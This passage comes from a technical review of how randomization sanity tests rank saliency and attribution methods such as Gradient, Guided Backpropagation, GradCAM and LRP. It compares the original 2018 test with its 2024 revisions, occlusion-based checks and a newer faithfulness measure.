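Method A has lost most of the similarity it could lose, while method B has lost almost none. Both would get the same verdict under a fixed threshold. The ceiling also helps account for noise, because a noisy method's maps will disagree even between good networks. For a random attribution, the floor and the ceiling would both be near zero, so the test could not show any sensitivity. The cattle study used only 12 images for its layer-by-layer check, so its reference points may be imprecise, but others could easily copy the design.

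### How the rankings change

Hedström and colleagues ranked ten attribution methods and a random attribution with both the original and the efficient test. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and LeNet on MNIST. The two tests produced very different rankings.

The next table lists the results for individual methods from the 2018 and 2024 papers. A rise in SSIM after smoothing makes a method look less sensitive to the weights. A dash means there is no separate statement about the method.

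| Method | Original test, 2018 | SSIM after smoothing, 2024 | Rank in the efficient test, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes | Rises strongly | Below Guided Backpropagation |
| SmoothGrad | – | Rises strongly | Below Guided Backpropagation, sometimes below random attribution |
| Saliency | – | Rises strongly | – |
| GradCAM | Passes | – | Sometimes below random attribution |
| Guided Backpropagation | Fails | Barely changes | Above Gradient and SmoothGrad |
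| LRP-z+ | – | Barely changes | – |
| LRP-epsilon | – | – | Sometimes below random attribution |
| Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient | Mixed | – | – |

The smoothed test reduces Gradient's advantage over Guided Backpropagation, but not necessarily enough to reverse their order. The largest gap between methods narrowed only slightly after smoothing. Reversing the layer order also had only a small effect on the ranking. The large changes in rank come from the efficient test, which replaces similarity with entropy and ignores the partly randomized networks. The comparison doesn't show which of these two changes moved Guided Backpropagation up.

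#### The choice of measure

Changing the measure alone can reverse a ranking. *qZACH-ViT* randomizes all the weights of a vision transformer and compares the maps of six methods on 28 images, using four measures. The experiment includes no partly randomized networks, so layer order plays no role.

Of the six methods, RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. The two rollout methods combine the transformer's attention weights across layers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how different two maps are, so a higher value means more sensitivity. On the other three measures, more sensitivity means a lower value.

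| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top tenth | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 | 0.0890 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.0210 |
| Token Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.0373 |
| The model's own maps | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 | 0.0102 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 | 0.0002 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 | 0.0000 |

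Integrated Gradients is the most sensitive method by cosine similarity but fifth by overlap, while RISE is fifth by cosine similarity and first by overlap. The two rankings are close to the reverse of each other, with a rank correlation of −0.77.

*qZACH-ViT* concludes that Integrated Gradients is the most clearly sensitive method under all four measures, but in its own figures Integrated Gradients comes fifth out of six on both rank correlation and overlap. Another reason not to rank the methods by these figures is that many of the differences may be due to chance, since 28 images is a small sample and even unrelated maps would have an overlap of about 0.10.

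#### The choice of images and networks

A ranking of methods from a small sample could also depend on which images are in it. *Playing the network backward* checked whether the images whose Gradient maps stay similar after randomization are also the ones whose maps from the paper's own method stay similar. They mostly aren't, with a correlation across images between −0.10 and 0.30, depending on the network and the similarity measure. Two similarity measures applied to the same method agreed much better, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.82.

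Hedström and colleagues found that rankings also vary between tasks, which happens with other kinds of tests too. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) ranked methods by removing parts of the input and found that the rankings were inconsistent across networks, datasets and orders of removal. They were much more stable across training stages of the same network.

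The 2024 ranking comes entirely from convolutional networks, so applying it to transformers is risky. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks of both kinds, under the same settings, and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers. For example, GradCAM and related methods were much less robust to small input changes on transformers with global attention. The benchmark covers faithfulness, localization, robustness, complexity and compute use, but not randomization, so it gives no direct evidence about the efficient test's ranking on transformers.

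### Random attribution as a control

A random attribution contains no information about the network, so a good test should rank it last. In the comparison by Hedström and colleagues, it consistently ranked lower under the efficient test than under the original one, which is the best evidence in the 2024 paper that the new ranking is an improvement. In some settings, however, LRP-epsilon, GradCAM and SmoothGrad ranked below the random attribution by small margins.

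Either these methods are no better than random numbers in those settings, or the test ranks them too low. The formula suggests that the test is at least part of the problem, because a random attribution has an expected score of zero, and any method whose entropy falls after randomization will rank below that, however closely its maps follow the network.

This can easily happen with GradCAM, which sets negative values to zero, so its maps can contain large areas of zeros. Suppose that half the pixels in the trained network's map are zero and the rest are spread evenly over the other 99 bins, which gives an entropy of 2.99 nats. If the random network's map highlights completely different places and 55% of its pixels are zero, its entropy is 2.76 nats and the score is −0.08. GradCAM would then rank just below random numbers, even though its map had changed completely.

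SmoothGrad and LRP-epsilon have no such step, but the entropy of their maps can start so high that it has little room to rise. In LRP-epsilon, noise could cause this high starting entropy. A low score would then reflect a real weakness, because noisy maps are harder to read, but it would not mean that the map is unrelated to the network.

The control is also less strict than it seems. Zero is a middling score in the efficient test, so a random attribution ranks near the bottom only if most real methods score above zero. In the experiment by Wickstrøm and colleagues, four of the five methods had negative scores, so a random attribution with a score of zero would have ranked second.

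### Have the new rankings held up?

No other group seems to have repeated the ten-method comparison, or to have applied the smoothed test in a way that would allow ranks to be compared. Other groups have used the efficient test a little more.

The best outside evidence comes from Klotz and colleagues, who applied the efficient test to ResNet classifiers of satellite images. GradCAM did better than their random baseline on all three datasets, so its occasional low rank in 2024 did not recur. LRP did worse than the baseline on one dataset. They didn't test Guided Backpropagation, Gradient or SmoothGrad, so their results can't confirm the most striking change in the 2024 ranking.

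Wickstrøm and colleagues did include Guided Backpropagation, but they scored uncertainty maps, so their results aren't evidence about the ranking either. The results also aren't fully independent, because Wickstrøm co-wrote the MetaQuantus paper.

The revised tests have spread faster in reference works than in experiments. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes both as variants of the original test, and DFKI's catalogue treats averaging over noisy inputs as an option within a single randomization measure. Papers that introduce new attribution methods usually report some form of the original test.

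*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) at least compares the layer orders. It uses Quantus to test a method that explains distances between a network's internal representations. The correlations with the original map were as follows:

| Order | Step or layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | 0.09 | 0.28 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Bottom-up | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.22 | −0.18 |
| One layer at a time | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.92 |

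Both cumulative orders lead to the same verdict, that the maps depend on the network. Only the one-layer version shows that randomizing one of the layers barely changes the maps. The experiment uses a single attribution method, so it can't show how the order affects a ranking of methods.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) introduces another variant, which randomizes ten layers chosen at random. This avoids a fixed order but makes the test milder for larger networks. The paper's two transformers are ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, which has twice as many blocks, so ten layers are about half as large a share of it. Differences in test results between small and large models could therefore come from the test instead of the explanations.

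### Occlusion tests as outside evidence

Without correct maps, the only way to check a ranking is to compare it with a different kind of measurement. Binder and colleagues used occlusion on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For each map, they found the 30 patches with the highest average score and replaced them one after another with the same patches from a blurred copy of the image. If the map is good, the network's confidence should fall quickly.

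Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat Gradient, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients. This result depends only on the highest-scoring parts of each map, because 30 non-overlapping patches, each 8 or 15 pixels wide, cover about 4% or 13% of a 224 × 224 pixel image.

The efficient test also puts Guided Backpropagation above Gradient, but this is weak support for the occlusion results because two tests would agree on a single pair half the time by chance. The results for LRP may not conflict, even though the efficient test sometimes ranks LRP-epsilon below random numbers. LRP-epsilon often behaves like Input × Gradient, which also did badly under occlusion, whereas the LRP variants that Binder and colleagues used include rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently.

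#### Why occlusion is an imperfect referee

Occlusion has its own biases, because confidence can fall either when the network loses important information or when a partly blurred image is unlike anything it saw in training. Binder and colleagues chose blurring to reduce this problem, since it keeps the colours of a patch while removing its texture. They also point out that the many ways to alter a patch will each give different measurements.

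Blurring may even favour Guided Backpropagation. It changes patches with sharp edges far more than uniform ones, and Guided Backpropagation highlights edges, so its top patches are likely to be those that blurring changes most. This advantage is fair if the network relies on those edges, but an edge detector that doesn't use the network might benefit in the same way. Including one as a control would show how much of the result comes from the blurring.

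Gradient has a disadvantage for a different reason. It measures the effect of a small change, whereas occlusion removes a feature. For f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 10), the gradient is (3, 1), so the first feature scores higher. But setting the first feature to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 10. Gradient would do badly on an occlusion test here even though it describes the slope of the function exactly. This difference can't explain why Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients also did badly, because both take the size of the input into account.

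Retraining the network on the altered images removes some of the unfamiliarity, but Cai, Ardoin and colleagues show in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that it also creates a new distortion. The standard procedure removes the highest-scoring features and retrains the network, and accuracy should drop if the map is good. However, features with negative scores stay in the image and can still carry information about the correct class. The retrained network learns to use them, so its accuracy stays high and the test underrates a good map.

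Cai and colleagues instead keep the top features and remove the rest. Their fastest version retrains only the final layer, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining. Another remedy, from *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, is to replace the removed features with realistic content from a generative model. Either method could be a better check on the randomization tests, but neither has shown whether Guided Backpropagation deserves its higher rank.

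Occlusion and randomization also measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes faithfulness measures by the inputs they compare, how they assess the network's responses and how they combine the results. Its scheme covers only tests of a fixed model, which include occlusion but not randomization. A method can do well on one and badly on the other without either result being wrong. Guided Backpropagation, for example, may be good at finding the parts of a photograph that the network needs but unable to show which class they support.

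### Should the scores rank methods at all?

Binder and colleagues think the revised tests do not change the verdicts. They write that the similarity score "should only be used as a binary test" for an effect of randomization, and not to choose between two methods that both pass. They base this partly on problems with noise and top-down randomization, which the revised tests try to fix. But they also argue that randomization turns a trained network into an implausible one, so it is unclear what we can learn from the size of the change about explanations of the trained network.

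Hedström and colleagues think repaired scores can help compare methods if researchers also use other measures. They write that "no evaluation metric in isolation is sufficient" and suggest combining the smoothed and efficient tests in future work. Weber and Lapuschkin co-wrote both papers, so the two positions don't come from rival groups. Another, more practical argument for ranking is that a yes/no check doesn't help someone choose a method if all ten pass.

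Once noise and layer order are accounted for, the remaining disagreement is about whether a larger change in the attributions is better. The earlier example of a linear function with two inputs suggests that it isn't. Changing the weights switched which feature had the larger absolute score under Gradient, but not under Input × Gradient. Yet neither method is less faithful than the other, because Gradient gives the exact slopes and Input × Gradient gives the exact contributions to the output.

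If we compare absolute scores by rank, Gradient looks perfectly sensitive and Input × Gradient looks completely insensitive. Smoothing wouldn't change this because there is no noise to remove, nor would reversing the layer order, because there is only one layer. The efficient test gives both methods a score of zero because each feature has its own bin before and after randomization. This avoids a false ranking, but only because the test doesn't detect the change in either map.

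The example means that a higher score needs support from another kind of evidence before it counts as greater faithfulness, though very large differences between methods may still be informative. Guided Backpropagation's new rank has some support from occlusion, but the class comparisons by Sixt and colleagues count against it. Most of the other changes in rank have no such evidence for or against them.

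#### Comparing the map with the change in the network

A more direct solution is to measure how much the network's behaviour changes and check whether the map changes accordingly. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) do this in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* with a measure called Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF), which needs no threshold.

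This would handle the ResNet-34 case in which randomizing one layer left both the class scores and the map almost unchanged. That result lowers the method's score on the randomization test, but it should raise the score on a measure of matching changes. A random attribution should score badly on such a measure, because its maps change by the same amount however much the network changes.

It is hard to decide what counts as an equal change, because a network's outputs and a saliency map have different scales and dimensions, and the relation between weights and outputs is highly nonlinear. Hedström and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations did not account for this, and they use differential geometry to do so. They applied GEF to images, text and tables, and to explanations ranging from local linear approximations to descriptions written by language models.

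GEF moves away from the idea behind both revised tests, that a faithful map should change or become disordered as much as possible. It doesn't confirm the 2024 ranking. Three of its authors also wrote the 2024 paper, so GEF would benefit from outside checks, which the revised tests still lack too.
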